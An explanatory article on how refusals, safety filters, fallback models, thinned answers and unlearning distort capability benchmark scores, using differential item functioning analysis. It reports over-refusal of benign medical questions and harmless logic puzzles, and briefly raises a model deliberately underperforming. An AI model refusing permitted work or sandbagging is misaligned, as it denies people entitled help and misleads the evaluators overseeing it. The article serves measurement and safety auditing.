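# Detecting when safety-relevant content biases capability measurements of AI models

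## What it means for sensitive content to bias a capability score

A capability benchmark is a set of questions or tasks that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. Some benchmarks include questions on subjects that developers restrict for safety, such as dangerous pathogens or software exploits. A model can fail such a question because it lacks the knowledge, or because safety training or a separate filter kept it from answering. The usual score is the share of questions answered correctly, so it doesn't distinguish between these failures. For about fifty years, researchers in psychometrics, the study of measurement by tests, have worked on the closely related problem of distinguishing questions that are merely hard from those that are unfair to a particular group of test-takers.

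Suppose a benchmark has 100 biology questions, 20 of them on virology. Models A and B are equally good at biology, and each would get 80 percent right on both the virology questions and the rest if it answered everything. Model A answers everything and scores 80. Model B declines the virology questions and scores 64. Model C is worse at biology than either, answers everything and scores 70. The leaderboard ranks B last, even though B outscores C on the 80 questions they both answered, and someone who sees only the three totals can't tell that this has happened.

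Real models are often less strict than B. In *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of refusals in biology, most of the models that did best at refusing dangerous prompts still answered over 85 percent of the benign ones, some of which were deliberately borderline. At that rate B would decline fewer than three of its twenty virology questions. But *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), which tested 16 pairings of a model with the software that lets it act as an agent, found that refusal followed the surface wording of a request rather than the underlying biology. A model can therefore lose points on a harmless question because it contains an alarming keyword, while losing none on a harder question in plainer language.

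### From totals to individual answers

A total score discards the pattern of answers that might expose the problem, but a response matrix keeps it. The matrix is a table with a row for each model and a column for each item (one benchmark question or task), and each cell records whether that model passed that item. Stanford AIMS Lab, which publishes a textbook on AI measurement, treats the response matrix as the field's basic data structure. In the example, A's twenty wrong answers are scattered across its row. B's row has the same scatter outside virology, plus a solid block of twenty failures in virology. The block is suggestive, but a model that had never learned any virology would produce it too. To go further, an auditor needs to predict how a model of a given ability should do on each item.

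Item response theory, the branch of psychometrics that models single answers rather than totals, supplies one. Its two-parameter logistic model, which Thissen, in *A Selective Intellectual History of Differential Item Functioning Analysis*, credits to Allan Birnbaum's work of 1968, gives the chance of a correct answer as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

A model's ability, θ, can't be observed directly, so analysts estimate it from the model's answers to items meant to measure it. Each item has a difficulty b, the ability at which a model passes it half the time, and a discrimination a, which is how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability around that point.

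For an item with a discrimination (a) of 1.5 and a difficulty (b) of 0.5, and a model with an ability (θ) of 1.0, a(θ − b) is 0.75. Since exp(−0.75) is about 0.47, the model's chance of passing is 1/1.47, or 68 percent. A model with an ability of 0 has a 32 percent chance. If the discrimination were 3, the same two models would have chances of 82 and 18 percent, so the item would separate them better.

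The natural logarithm of the odds of success is a linear function of ability: ln(P/(1 − P)) = a(θ − b). It is measured in logits. When a equals 1, each extra unit of ability adds one logit, so researchers commonly express ability and difficulty in logits. The zero point is a convention, and analysts usually fix the scale by standardizing ability within one of the groups they compare.

### Differential item functioning

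Differential item functioning (DIF) occurs when models of equal ability have different chances of passing an item depending on which group they belong to. The analyst compares a focal group, whose scores are suspect, with a reference group. Here the focal group is the more heavily safeguarded models, and the reference group is models with fewer safeguards. Suppose the item above is about virology, and that it functions for the focal group as if its difficulty were 1.5 instead of 0.5. A reference model with an ability of 1.0 still passes 68 percent of the time, but a focal model with the same ability and knowledge of biology passes only 32 percent of the time.

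Suppose instead that the item has a difficulty of 0.5 for everyone, but the reference models have an ability of 1.0 and the focal models an ability of 0. The pass rates are again 68 and 32 percent, but there is no DIF because the item correctly reflects that the focal models know less. Testing specialists call such a real difference "impact", and Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, separate it from DIF by comparing test takers of equal ability. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, likewise note that one company's models may be safer than another's on average without any item showing DIF.

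So a gap in raw pass rates, however wide, does not establish bias. Some early studies of test bias relied on such gaps, but *Detecting and Correcting Test Item Bias with a Logistic Response Model* points out that this method works only if ability has the same distribution in every group. That is not a safe assumption for AI models, since a developer has most reason to safeguard its strongest ones. Equal pass rates can also hide bias. If the focal models in the example had an ability of 2.0, they would pass the virology item 68 percent of the time, the same as reference models of ability 1.0, and a comparison of raw pass rates would miss a full unit of DIF.

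Matching models on ability is difficult because analysts estimate ability from the answers. If many of those answers are refusals, the estimate for the focal group falls and absorbs part of the bias. Analysts therefore base the comparison on anchor items, which they assume to be free of DIF. Here the natural candidates are neutral items, which test the same ability as the sensitive items without touching a restricted subject. The sensitive items are the ones suspected of bias.

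In the virology example, the focal group's curve has the same shape as the reference group's but lies one unit further along the ability scale. This is uniform DIF, in which the shift is the same at every ability. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) checked a university physics test for uniform DIF and measured its size as the difference in estimated item difficulty between the groups. In non-uniform DIF, the shift changes with ability, as it does when an item discriminates less well in one group. The two curves may even cross, so that the item favors one group among weak test-takers and the other among strong ones. *Detecting and Correcting Test Item Bias* describes a reading test calibrated on white sixth graders, in which several items on natural-science passages were harder and less discriminating for Black students.

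Refusals would probably produce the non-uniform kind. If a focal model declines an item 40 percent of the time regardless of its ability, and otherwise answers as a reference model of equal ability would, its chance of passing is 0.6 times the reference chance. The table compares this with the uniform shift of one unit in difficulty for the same item as before, showing the gap to the reference group in logits.

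| Ability | Reference group passes | Focal group passes, uniform shift | Focal group passes, 40% refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 9.5% | 2.3% (gap 1.50) | 5.7% (gap 0.55) |
| 1 | 67.9% | 32.1% (gap 1.50) | 40.8% (gap 1.12) |
| 3 | 97.7% | 90.5% (gap 1.50) | 58.6% (gap 3.40) |

A strong enough model can overcome a uniform shift in difficulty by passing even the harder version of the item, but a model that declines 40 percent of the time cannot score above 60 percent, however much it knows. Refusals therefore lower the scores of the most capable models the most, and those are the models whose dangerous capabilities auditors most want to measure. Actual refusal rates surely vary with the model and the wording, so the table illustrates a mechanism and is not a prediction for any particular benchmark.

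### Measurement invariance

DIF concerns one item at a time. The matching condition for a whole test is measurement invariance, which Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, defines as

F(x | w, v) = F(x | w) for all (x, w, v)

where x is the set of answers, w the unobserved ability, v the group and F the distribution function. In words: among test-takers of the same ability, the answers follow the same distribution whichever group the test-takers belong to. Meredith credits the definition to Gideon Mellenbergh and proves that it is equivalent to the independence of answers and group once ability is given. Applied to models A and B, this means that an auditor who already knows a model's ability learns nothing more about its likely answers on hearing that it has safeguards. Under the two-parameter logistic model, every item must have the same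 a and the same b in both groups. An item with DIF breaks the condition. (Weaker levels of invariance ask for only some of the parameters to match.)

The definition allows the groups to differ in ability. Meredith assumes that ability and group are related, since the question would otherwise be trivial. Meredith also warns that invariance holds only for a particular grouping. A test might be invariant between men and women but no longer invariant once the analyst divides each sex by age. Similarly, a benchmark could be invariant between safeguarded and unsafeguarded models but not when an auditor also separates them by developer.

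Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) apply Meredith's definition to AI in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*. They mainly criticize giving language models human personality and intelligence tests, but their conclusion also applies to comparisons between models. Without invariance, either the test is flawed or what it measures differs between the groups. The second is possible here, because virology might be a partly separate ability from the rest of biology, and one group of models might have less of it.

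### Where the tools came from

*50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) recounts how the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 set off a wave of research into whether educational and employment tests discriminated. At first researchers compared whole scores with later outcomes. T. Anne Cleary, for example, studied whether SAT scores mispredicted the college grades of Black students. This method assumes that the grades themselves are fair. Examining individual test items avoids the need for an outside measure, and in the 1970s researchers turned to that approach. *A Method of Assessing Bias in Test Items* (Scheuneman, 1979) called an item unbiased if people of the same ability have the same probability of answering it correctly regardless of ethnic group. Frederic Lord had meanwhile applied item response theory to the question. In SAT data, he found that 38 of 85 items had significantly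 different parameters for Black and white examinees, though Thissen notes that Lord's statistical test was prone to exaggerated results. Studying items did not settle what fairness is, and in 2001 the testing researcher Nancy Cole concluded that nobody had found a statistic that could unambiguously mark an item as fair or unfair.

Researchers have recently begun to run DIF analyses on AI benchmarks, and the effects can be large. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared English with other languages on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. On average, 48.3 percent of the tested items on MGSM and 31.8 percent on MMLU showed significant DIF. The average shift in difficulty was 1.14 logits on MGSM and 1.50 on MMLU. Across both benchmarks, this changes the chance of a correct answer by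 roughly 22 percentage points for a model whose ability matches the item's difficulty. Stewart and colleagues grouped models by developer and by whether their weights are open, which is closer to grouping them by safeguards. However, their items were harmful requests from the safety benchmark HarmBench, where refusing is the right answer. No published study seems to have used DIF analysis to compare sensitive and neutral capability items, with safeguarded and unsafeguarded models as the groups.

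### Contamination in both directions

Meredith suspected that item bias generally comes from unobserved variables irrelevant to what the test's makers wanted to measure. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* puts that idea into an equation, writing the response of model i to item j as

Y = λθ + γN + z

Here θ is the quantity of interest, N is a nuisance that affects several items at once, λ and γ are item j's weights on θ and N, and z is the part specific to that item. Because N affects many items in the same direction, adding more items of the same sort does not average it away.

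On a capability benchmark, θ is knowledge and N is the tendency to decline. The weight γ is negative for sensitive items and close to zero for neutral ones, so safety measures lower the score. Whether that makes the score wrong depends on what it is used for. For an ordinary user who wants to know how much help model B will give with biology homework, 64 is accurate. As an estimate of what B knows, it is 16 points too low, and assessing dangerous capabilities usually requires that estimate. Anyone who takes B's zero in virology as a sign of ignorance will conclude that the model needs little protection, when it has the knowledge and would reveal it if a user got around the refusals or the developer relaxed them. The bias also distorts rankings. A laboratory that used them to choose a model for plant biology would pick C over B, even though C is weaker at biology, and developers would learn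 that caution lowers their models' rank.

On a safety benchmark the roles are reversed, so θ is the disposition to behave safely and ability is the nuisance. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) fitted item response models to the answers of up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks, counting a response as a pass if the benchmark rewards it. That procedure does not guarantee that the resulting scale measures safety alone. Ability could raise the score, because a model needs some knowledge of biology to recognize a hazard hidden in a protein structure file. *BioSecBench-Refusal* found that even frontier models missed many concealed threats. Ability could also lower the score. A weak model that willingly attempts a software exploit but produces broken code may look harmless to a judge who rates the output, while a stronger model that is no more willing produces code that works.

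The second case is the worrying one for a developer deciding whether to release a model, because a good safety score that rests on incompetence offers no assurance about a more capable successor, even if the successor is no more willing to help with an attack. In a ranking, either effect can reorder models that are equally inclined to refuse. Which models rank higher depends on whether the benchmark's items mostly require a model to recognize harm or mostly give it a chance to carry harm out.

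## How safety training and safety filters change scores on sensitive questions

Model B in the earlier example lost points only by declining to answer. Real safeguards can change a score in at least six ways. The model may refuse, a separate filter may block the request or the answer, or the system may hand the request to a weaker model. The model may also answer in less detail, or in a form that the scoring program can't read. Finally, the developer may have removed the knowledge from the model altogether. An auditor needs to know which of these happened because they affect the response matrix differently, and some are almost undetectable in it.

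### Refusals and blocks

A refusal comes from the model itself. During safety training, developers reward the model for declining certain requests, and this tendency becomes part of its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Unless the evaluator records refusals separately, a refused item appears in the matrix as an ordinary failure, as in model B's row. The response usually contains a recognizable apology or explanation, but a matrix of right and wrong answers doesn't include the text.

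A filter, or classifier, is a separate AI system, usually a smaller one, that screens requests, answers or both. A blocked item also shows up as a failure, but the model may never have seen the question, and the result depends on how the evaluator accessed the model. For example, the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a system card, the report on safety and performance that accompanies a release. The card lists new filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and attempts to copy the model's abilities (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's apps automatically send a flagged request to the company's most recent Claude Opus model. The Messages API, the interface for programmers, blocks the request by default and gives a reason, though programmers can opt in to the substitute model. The same question can therefore produce either no answer or another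 model's answer.

### The biomedical study of Claude Fable 5

*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, July 2026) compared Fable 5 with two older Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, and with OpenAI's GPT-5. Four of its eight benchmarks contain only text: MedQA (questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam), PubMedQA (questions about research abstracts), MedXpertQA (specialist board-exam questions) and RareBench (rare diseases to diagnose from a list of symptoms). The other four add images such as scans and tissue slides.

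Each model received each question once, with no worked examples and no instruction to reason step by step. A program scored the answers against fixed keys, without an AI judge. The researchers counted a response as a refusal if the API returned refusal as the reason for stopping or if the text matched a fixed list of phrases. Their count therefore combines refusals by the model with blocks by a filter.

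Fable 5 refused 1,945 questions on six of the eight benchmarks. The paper's discussion lists five, but its figures show six. Fable 5's refusal rate on those six ranged from 8.0 percent on the image version of MedXpertQA to 99.4 percent on RareBench. The other three models refused at most 0.4 percent of the text questions. The table gives results for three of the text benchmarks, with raw accuracy for the comparison models.

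| | MedQA | PubMedQA | MedXpertQA (text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,273 | 1,000 | 2,450 |
| Fable 5, share refused | 17.4% | 20.0% | 12.4% |
| Fable 5, raw accuracy | 79.7% | 65.0% | 57.7% |
| Fable 5, answered-only accuracy | 96.6% | 81.3% | 66.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | 95.0% | 75.2% | 52.7% |
| Opus 4.6 | 94.3% | 76.6% | 50.5% |
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 71.7% | 54.6% |

Fable 5, Anthropic's newest model, ranks first on MedQA and PubMedQA when only answered questions are scored. It ranks last on both by raw accuracy, which counts refusals as wrong and so makes it appear to know less medicine than its predecessors. On MedXpertQA, it ranks first even by raw accuracy.

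The refusals were concentrated in basic science. Step 1 of the licensing exam, which covers preclinical subjects such as physiology and pharmacology, accounted for 92.3 percent of the refused MedQA questions but only 45.1 percent of the answered ones. These shares imply that Fable 5 refused about 30 percent of the Step 1 questions and 3 percent of the rest. Basic science was also overrepresented in the image version of MedXpertQA, which has its own category labels, making up 62.5 percent of refusals against a baseline share of 13.6 percent.

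Fable 5 missed 258 MedQA questions, counting refusals. All three other models answered 215 of these (83.3 percent) correctly, so Okonkwo and colleagues conclude that difficulty does not explain most of the misses. That figure needs a baseline, because the other models are very accurate on MedQA. Their scores imply that all three were right on at least 85 percent of the whole benchmark, so the questions Fable 5 missed were about as easy for them as the average question. This still supports the conclusion, because a model that fails for lack of knowledge should mostly miss questions that are hard for other models too.

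The equivalent figure is 34.6 percent on PubMedQA and 13.0 percent on MedXpertQA. The researchers infer that more of the misses on these two benchmarks were on hard questions. This is partly right, since refusals make up only 57 percent of Fable 5's misses on PubMedQA and 29 percent on MedXpertQA, compared with 86 percent on MedQA. But the other models also get fewer questions right on these two benchmarks, which lowers the figure regardless of why Fable 5 failed.

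Answered-only accuracy can also mislead, because the answered questions are not a random sample of the benchmark. Fable 5's 96.6 percent on MedQA comes from a set with relatively little basic science, while the other models' scores cover the whole benchmark. If Fable 5 is weaker in basic science than in clinical medicine, 96.6 percent overstates its medical knowledge. To equal GPT-5 over all of MedQA, Fable 5 would have to get about 93 percent of the refused questions right, so its lead of 0.6 points could easily be an effect of selection. The evidence from PubMedQA is firmer, because Fable 5 would have to get only 58 percent of the refused questions right to equal the best of the other models.

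Selection is extreme on RareBench, where Fable 5 refused 1,115 of the 1,122 cases and gave only six usable responses. The researchers then repeated the refused cases with a plainer prompt that no longer cast the model as a clinical decision support system, and Fable 5 refused 1,011 of them again. Its first diagnosis was correct on 39.4 percent of the 104 cases it answered, while the other models were correct on 20.9 to 27.7 percent of the full benchmark.

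Okonkwo and colleagues warn against reading this as a lead, and their breakdown by source shows why. Fable 5 refused 99.7 percent of the cases from RAMEDIS, a collection of mostly severe childhood metabolic disorders, but only 48.8 percent of those from a smaller collection called HMS, where almost all the answered cases were autoimmune and rheumatic diseases of adults. At these rates, RAMEDIS supplied more than half of the repeated cases but only two of the 104 answers. (The paper assigns the rates to the original prompt, but they match the total of 1,011 refusals under the plainer one.)

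Refusals were not fully predictable even within a subject. Fable 5 answered two cases of Marfan syndrome from the same collection and refused a third. The researchers tried each question only once, so they can't tell whether Fable 5 would refuse the third case every time or only sometimes. They also couldn't inspect the system to establish why any refusal happened.

They expected Opus 4.8 to answer blocked questions, as Anthropic's release documentation describes, but the API named Fable 5 as the responding model in all 1,945 cases. This happened because they used the Messages API, which by default blocks a question without passing it to another model. The logs also show that the filter acted at different points. Of the 305 refusals on the text version of MedXpertQA, 266 were empty, which suggests that the filter blocked them before the model began to answer. The other 39 contained substantial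 clinical reasoning, but a response matrix would record both kinds of refusal as the same failure.

### Blocks on harmless puzzles

*EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) reports heavy blocking on a benchmark that, unlike the biomedical questions, involves no sensitive subject. The benchmark's 600 items are computer-generated logic puzzles hidden in fictional letters, receipts and logbooks. A model has to reconstruct the facts and then take the action that the documents' rules require. Eisner tested 25 models, including Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026.

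A filter stopped 585 of Fable 5.1's 600 attempts, and one more failed for technical reasons. On the other 14, which included several of the hardest puzzles, the model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 out of 1 for recovering the facts. With missing answers counted as zero, it averaged 0.023 over all 600 puzzles, the lowest of the 25. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and older model from the same company, answered everything and scored 0.680. Fourteen selected puzzles are too few to rank Fable 5.1, but its scores on them make a general inability to solve such puzzles unlikely.

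The way a puzzle was presented also affected whether filters blocked it. For Claude Opus 5, filters blocked 176 items, including all 120 that stated the puzzle in formal notation, but let many of the prose versions through. In a matrix without refusal labels, this would look like a specific weakness in formal logic. An auditor who picks neutral items by subject alone could also end up with anchor items that the filters block.

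Answers can be missing for reasons other than a safeguard. Transmission failures, rather than filters, caused the loss of 50 of the 600 answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 157 from Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. An evaluator who records every missing answer as a refusal would overstate how often these models refuse.

### When a weaker model answers

A fallback is harder to notice than a block. The cell holds a real pass or failure, and the text looks like any other answer, but a different model wrote it. The row then combines results from the stronger model, which answers the neutral items, and the weaker model, which answers some or all of the sensitive ones. Without a record of which model produced each answer, any resulting drop in score looks exactly like a gap in the stronger model's knowledge. On questions that both models can answer, the fallback leaves no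 trace.

Comparing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with Fable 5 gives an unusually direct measurement of how safety filters change scores. The two models have the same weights, but Mythos 5 lacks the additional filters, and at launch only a small number of trusted partners could use it. Any difference between their scores therefore can't come from knowledge or safety training, so the comparison isolates the effect of the filters and the fallback. It can't measure the effect of refusals that both models learned in training, because these affect both alike.

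Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks that test coding in a command-line environment. Anthropic ran each model on the full set five times and reports in the system card that Mythos 5 scored 88.0 percent and Fable 5 scored 84.3 percent. In 20.9 percent of Fable 5's trials, a safeguard fired and Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of the task. Opus 4.8 scored 82.7 percent on its own. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 scored much closer together on some other benchmarks, with 80.3 and 80.0 percent on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering problems, and 85.0 percent each on OSWorld-Verified, which tests computer use.

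The 3.7-point gap on Terminal-Bench is larger than expected from replacing Mythos 5 with Opus 4.8 in some trials. Opus 4.8 scores 5.3 points lower overall, so using it in a fifth of the trials should lower the score by about 1.1 points if those trials were typical. The actual gap implies an average loss of about 18 points across the affected trials. The filters may have triggered mainly on tasks where Opus 4.8 is much weaker, or switching models mid-task may itself lower scores. With only 89 tasks, some of the gap could also be due to chance.

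The fallback still hid most of the score loss that blocking would have caused. If every affected trial had counted as a failure, Fable 5 could have scored at most 79.1 percent. The choice between using the fallback and counting refusals as failures mattered far more on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI measured 93.18 percent with the fallback and 55.56 percent with refusals counted as failures.

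The next pair of models shows a similar gap. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Fable scored 55.8 percent and Mythos 60.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a newer set of 66 tasks. Each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points, so the gap of 5.1 points is roughly twice its standard error. The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Anthropic's filters fired consistently on all the cybersecurity capability tests the company tried. When they fire, Opus 4.8 answers in place of Fable 5.1 on most interfaces, so an outside evaluator with access only to Fable 5.1 would in effect be measuring Opus 4.8. Anthropic concluded that the two perform almost identically on cybersecurity tasks and published no separate results for Fable 5.1. Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1 but runs with the safeguards off, produced working exploits in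 245 of 250 trials on a test built around the Firefox browser.

### Less detail and broken formats

A model can also comply with a request and still give a poorer answer. Researchers tested this with 494 prompts from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark that grades medical advice by awarding points for each listed item the answer contains. They wrote two versions of each prompt, both asking the same medical question. In one pair, the user's 76-year-old husband has suddenly begun to slur his words and drool. The user notices this while sorting fake receipts for stolen charity donations in the first version, and while sorting pledges for a charity drive in the second.

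The researchers excluded every pair in which either answer was a refusal or mainly discussed ethics. Among the remaining pairs, the answers to apparently malicious users were shorter, covered fewer points and scored lower, but their advice was no less accurate. When the two answers to a question contradicted each other, neither was consistently more likely to be right.

The effect was small and not always consistent, and HealthBench is known to favor long answers. Open-weight models modified not to refuse showed a similar pattern, so undetected partial refusals are less likely to be the whole explanation. How the effect appears in the scores depends on how the benchmark awards points. If the grading list rewards completeness, the score drops slightly, as if the item had become a little harder. If the matrix records only pass or fail, the effect appears only when it pushes an answer below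 the pass mark.

Models can't leave out detail when they answer multiple-choice questions. The same researchers rewrote questions about chemical, biological and nuclear hazards so that the user seemed to be a terrorist or criminal, and repeated each one until the model complied. Accuracy was mostly unchanged, except for two of Meta's Llama 3.1 models, which put their answers in the wrong format more often when the user seemed malicious. Their accuracy did not differ among correctly formatted answers, and other model families did not show the effect.

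A scoring program that looks for a letter after the word "answer" marks a response without one as wrong, even if the model named the right option in a sentence. In the matrix, this error looks like a lack of knowledge, and the cause can be found only by reading the response. Format errors also happen for reasons unrelated to safety. In the biomedical study, 43 of GPT-5's 1,122 RareBench responses went unscored, although the researchers counted no refusals among them. A higher rate of format errors on sensitive items than on comparable neutral ones would point to a safeguard.

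Developers can also weaken answers on purpose. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it announced a safeguard, invisible to users, against helping to build frontier AI models. According to the original notice, quoted in thezvi's blog post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the safeguard would limit the model's effectiveness by means such as modifying the prompt or steering the model's internal activity, without falling back to another model. After strong criticism, Anthropic replaced it within 48 hours with a visible fallback. Under the original design, neither the text nor the API's report of the responding model would have revealed the intervention, and the matrix would have contained only some extra wrong answers. A model that deliberately underperformed could produce the same pattern.

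### Removed knowledge

Developers can also try to ensure that a model lacks dangerous knowledge. They can leave texts about pathogens out of the training data, or train a finished model until it no longer produces the information, a technique called unlearning. If this works, the model attempts the sensitive items and gets them wrong, though guessing should still give it about 25 percent on questions with four options. The logs contain no refusals or substituted answers, and neither rewording the questions nor switching off the filters raises the score.

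The response matrix alone can't distinguish missing knowledge from refusals scored as wrong, and a differential item functioning (DIF) analysis would flag the same items in both cases. If a model doesn't know virology, its low virology score is accurate, and an auditor who adjusted it upward would overstate what the model knows. But unlearning sometimes suppresses knowledge without erasing it. If a little further training brings the answers back, the low score is accurate for an ordinary user but understates what someone who can retrain the model could get from it.

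### Filters change over time

Filters can change while a model's weights and name stay the same. On August 7, 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a retrained biology filter that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent in the company's tests. It also explained that the earlier filter had stopped ordinary exam questions in July because Anthropic had chosen to block almost all biology queries at launch, accepting many false alarms to release the model sooner.

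The new filter lets through many more everyday health and educational questions, so the July refusal rates on MedQA probably no longer apply. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback to another model, and these are the subjects where an audit of dangerous capabilities most needs an answer. The fallback model has also changed, from Opus 4.8 at launch to the newer Opus 5 by August, so Fable 5's measured virology score could have risen over the summer without any change in Fable 5's own ability. An auditor who combines July and September answers in one row is treating two different systems as one model.

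Filtering also varies among newer models. Anthropic deployed Fable 5.1 with the same biology safeguards as Fable 5, but in cybersecurity it began to allow searches for vulnerabilities in source code, though not in compiled programs. The company expected the cyber filters to raise fewer false alarms than they had at Fable 5's launch. Yet filters stopped 585 of Fable 5.1's attempts at the puzzles in *EnigmaForge*, compared with only 206 of Fable 5's. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 591 of the 600 puzzles and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol answered all of them, as Eisner reports. An auditor therefore cannot rely on a model's developer or release date to determine whether it is heavily filtered on a given benchmark.

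## Choosing the questions and models to compare

An auditor who suspects that safeguards are lowering a group of models' scores might start by comparing the group's accuracy on sensitive and neutral items. Suppose the heavily safeguarded models pass 80 percent of the neutral items and 55 percent of the sensitive ones, which are virology questions. The 25-point drop could come from suppression, or the virology questions may simply be harder than the rest of the benchmark. The auditor can't tell which from one group's scores, and also needs models with fewer safeguards to see how much harder the sensitive items are when safeguards suppress few answers.

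Suppose the reference group passes 80 percent of the neutral items and 70 percent of the sensitive ones.

| | Neutral items | Sensitive items | Gap in points | Gap in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference group | 80% | 70% | 10 | 0.54 |
| Focal group | 80% | 55% | 25 | 1.19 |
| Excess in the focal group | | | 15 | 0.65 |

The sensitive items are harder than the others by 0.54 logits for the reference group, and this gap is 0.65 logits larger for the focal group. Statisticians call the difference between the gaps an interaction, because the effect of sensitive content depends on the group. It means the focal group's odds of passing a sensitive item are about half what they would be with the reference group's gap.

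The calculation uses logits because percentages are compressed near 0 and 100. A weaker group that passes 60 percent of the neutral items and also finds the sensitive ones 0.54 logits harder would pass about 47 percent of those, a gap of 13 points. A group that passes 95 percent of the neutral items would show a gap of only 3 points. Measured in points, the weaker group would seem to suffer from bias when none exists. (The conversion is exact for a single item and only approximate for averages over items of mixed difficulty.)

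The argument assumes that, without safeguards, both groups would show the same gap. Subtracting one gap from the other removes anything that shifts a group's logits equally on both kinds of item, such as general ability, and anything that affects both groups equally, such as the difficulty of virology. It does not remove causes that affect only one group on one kind of item. Safeguards and a training set with few virology papers are both causes of this kind, and either could produce the same four percentages.

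### A comparison with neutral controls

David and Gervais (2026), in *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, show why the neutral items matter. They tested four open-weight models and a version of each that was modified to refuse less. Each model worked as an agent in a sandbox and made five attempts at each of 30 small tasks that involved finding or checking software vulnerabilities. They also added two sets of ordinary coding tasks as controls. The table gives success rates for the two pairs based on Google's Gemma 4.

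| | Security (30 tasks) | Ordinary coding (12 tasks) | Ordinary coding (8 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, official | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B, modified | 14.0% | 40.0% | 37.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B, official | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B, modified | 10.7% | 51.7% | 25.0% |

On the security tasks alone, this looks like a clear case of safeguards suppressing ability. But the modified versions are even further ahead on ordinary coding, where safeguards have little reason to act, so the interaction runs the wrong way for that explanation. The logs point in the same direction. None of the 31B model's security runs contained a refusal, and telling the official version that the work was authorized did not help it. (With so many scores at zero, the size of the interaction in logits means little.)

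In the other two pairs, based on Qwen2.5-Coder and Llama 3.1, the modified versions instead scored lower on security. The modified Llama model failed to use the tools correctly in 124 of 150 runs, compared with 35 for the original. David and Gervais therefore say that their pairs are "not clean causal counterfactuals", since a modification meant to reduce refusals can change other things too. They would want four findings together before blaming safeguards: the less restricted version does better, the official one refuses or leaves out more, the official one's losses come at steps specific to security work, and there is no comparable gap on ordinary coding.

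### Possible reference groups

The cleanest comparison is with the same weights with the safeguards switched off. Claude Mythos 5 is close to this for Claude Fable 5, but comparing the two isolates only the effect of the filters. To isolate the effect of safety training, a developer can train one model twice. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI's researchers did this with two methods of safety training, keeping the architecture, pretraining data and the rest of the post-training the same. They also compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, but noted that these also differ in architecture, data and overall capability. Even the controlled pair can't show the total effect of safety training, since both versions had some. Measuring the total effect would require a version with no safety training, which outsiders can't make for a closed model.

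With open weights, outsiders can at least approximate this comparison. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared aligned and unaligned versions of four open models across languages, including on XSTest, a benchmark of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. The aligned version of Gemma 3 27B refused 21 percent of prompts in Vietnamese and 11 percent in Korean, while the unaligned version refused 1 percent and none. The languages differed by only one point without alignment, so most of the 10-point gap came with alignment. This is the same design as above, with language in place of sensitive content, and it leaves the same doubt about what else differs between the two versions.

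The base model, which the developer has not yet trained to follow instructions or refuse requests, shares nearly all of the focal model's knowledge of pathogens. But it continues text rather than answering questions, so it usually needs worked examples in the prompt, and it lacks the later training that improves reasoning. These handicaps cancel out in the subtraction only if they lower its scores equally on both kinds of item. If post-training included a lot of coding practice and no virology, for example, the focal model's scores on neutral items would rise and its gap would widen even without any safeguard. Outsiders also rarely have access to base versions of the strongest closed models.

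Earlier models from the same developer are easier to get, but they also have safeguards. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 prompts about protein design, divided into benign, borderline and dual-use (useful for both research and harm). In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 32.9 percent of the benign prompts and Opus 4.7 refused 76.6 percent. Both refused all the dual-use prompts. An auditor who used Opus 4.5 as the reference for Opus 4.7 would find many extra refusals on the benign prompts but none on the most sensitive ones, and might conclude that sensitive content no longer affected the results.

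Safeguards can differ widely even between models of the same generation. In *BioTIER*, Claude Sonnet 4 refused 28.1 percent of the hazardous prompts, while Claude Opus 4 refused just over 90 percent.

Other developers' models offer much more choice. Across the 52 models in BioTIER, refusal of hazardous prompts ranged from 5.6 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But developers differ in much besides safeguards, including their training data and the strength of their models. After adjusting for task and risk level, Weidener and colleagues estimated that the odds of a refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others, with a 95 percent interval from about 6 to 78 after also adjusting for repeated answers from the same model. If the focal group is mostly Anthropic's models, the comparison can't separate the effect of Anthropic's safeguards from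 the effect of anything else specific to Anthropic.

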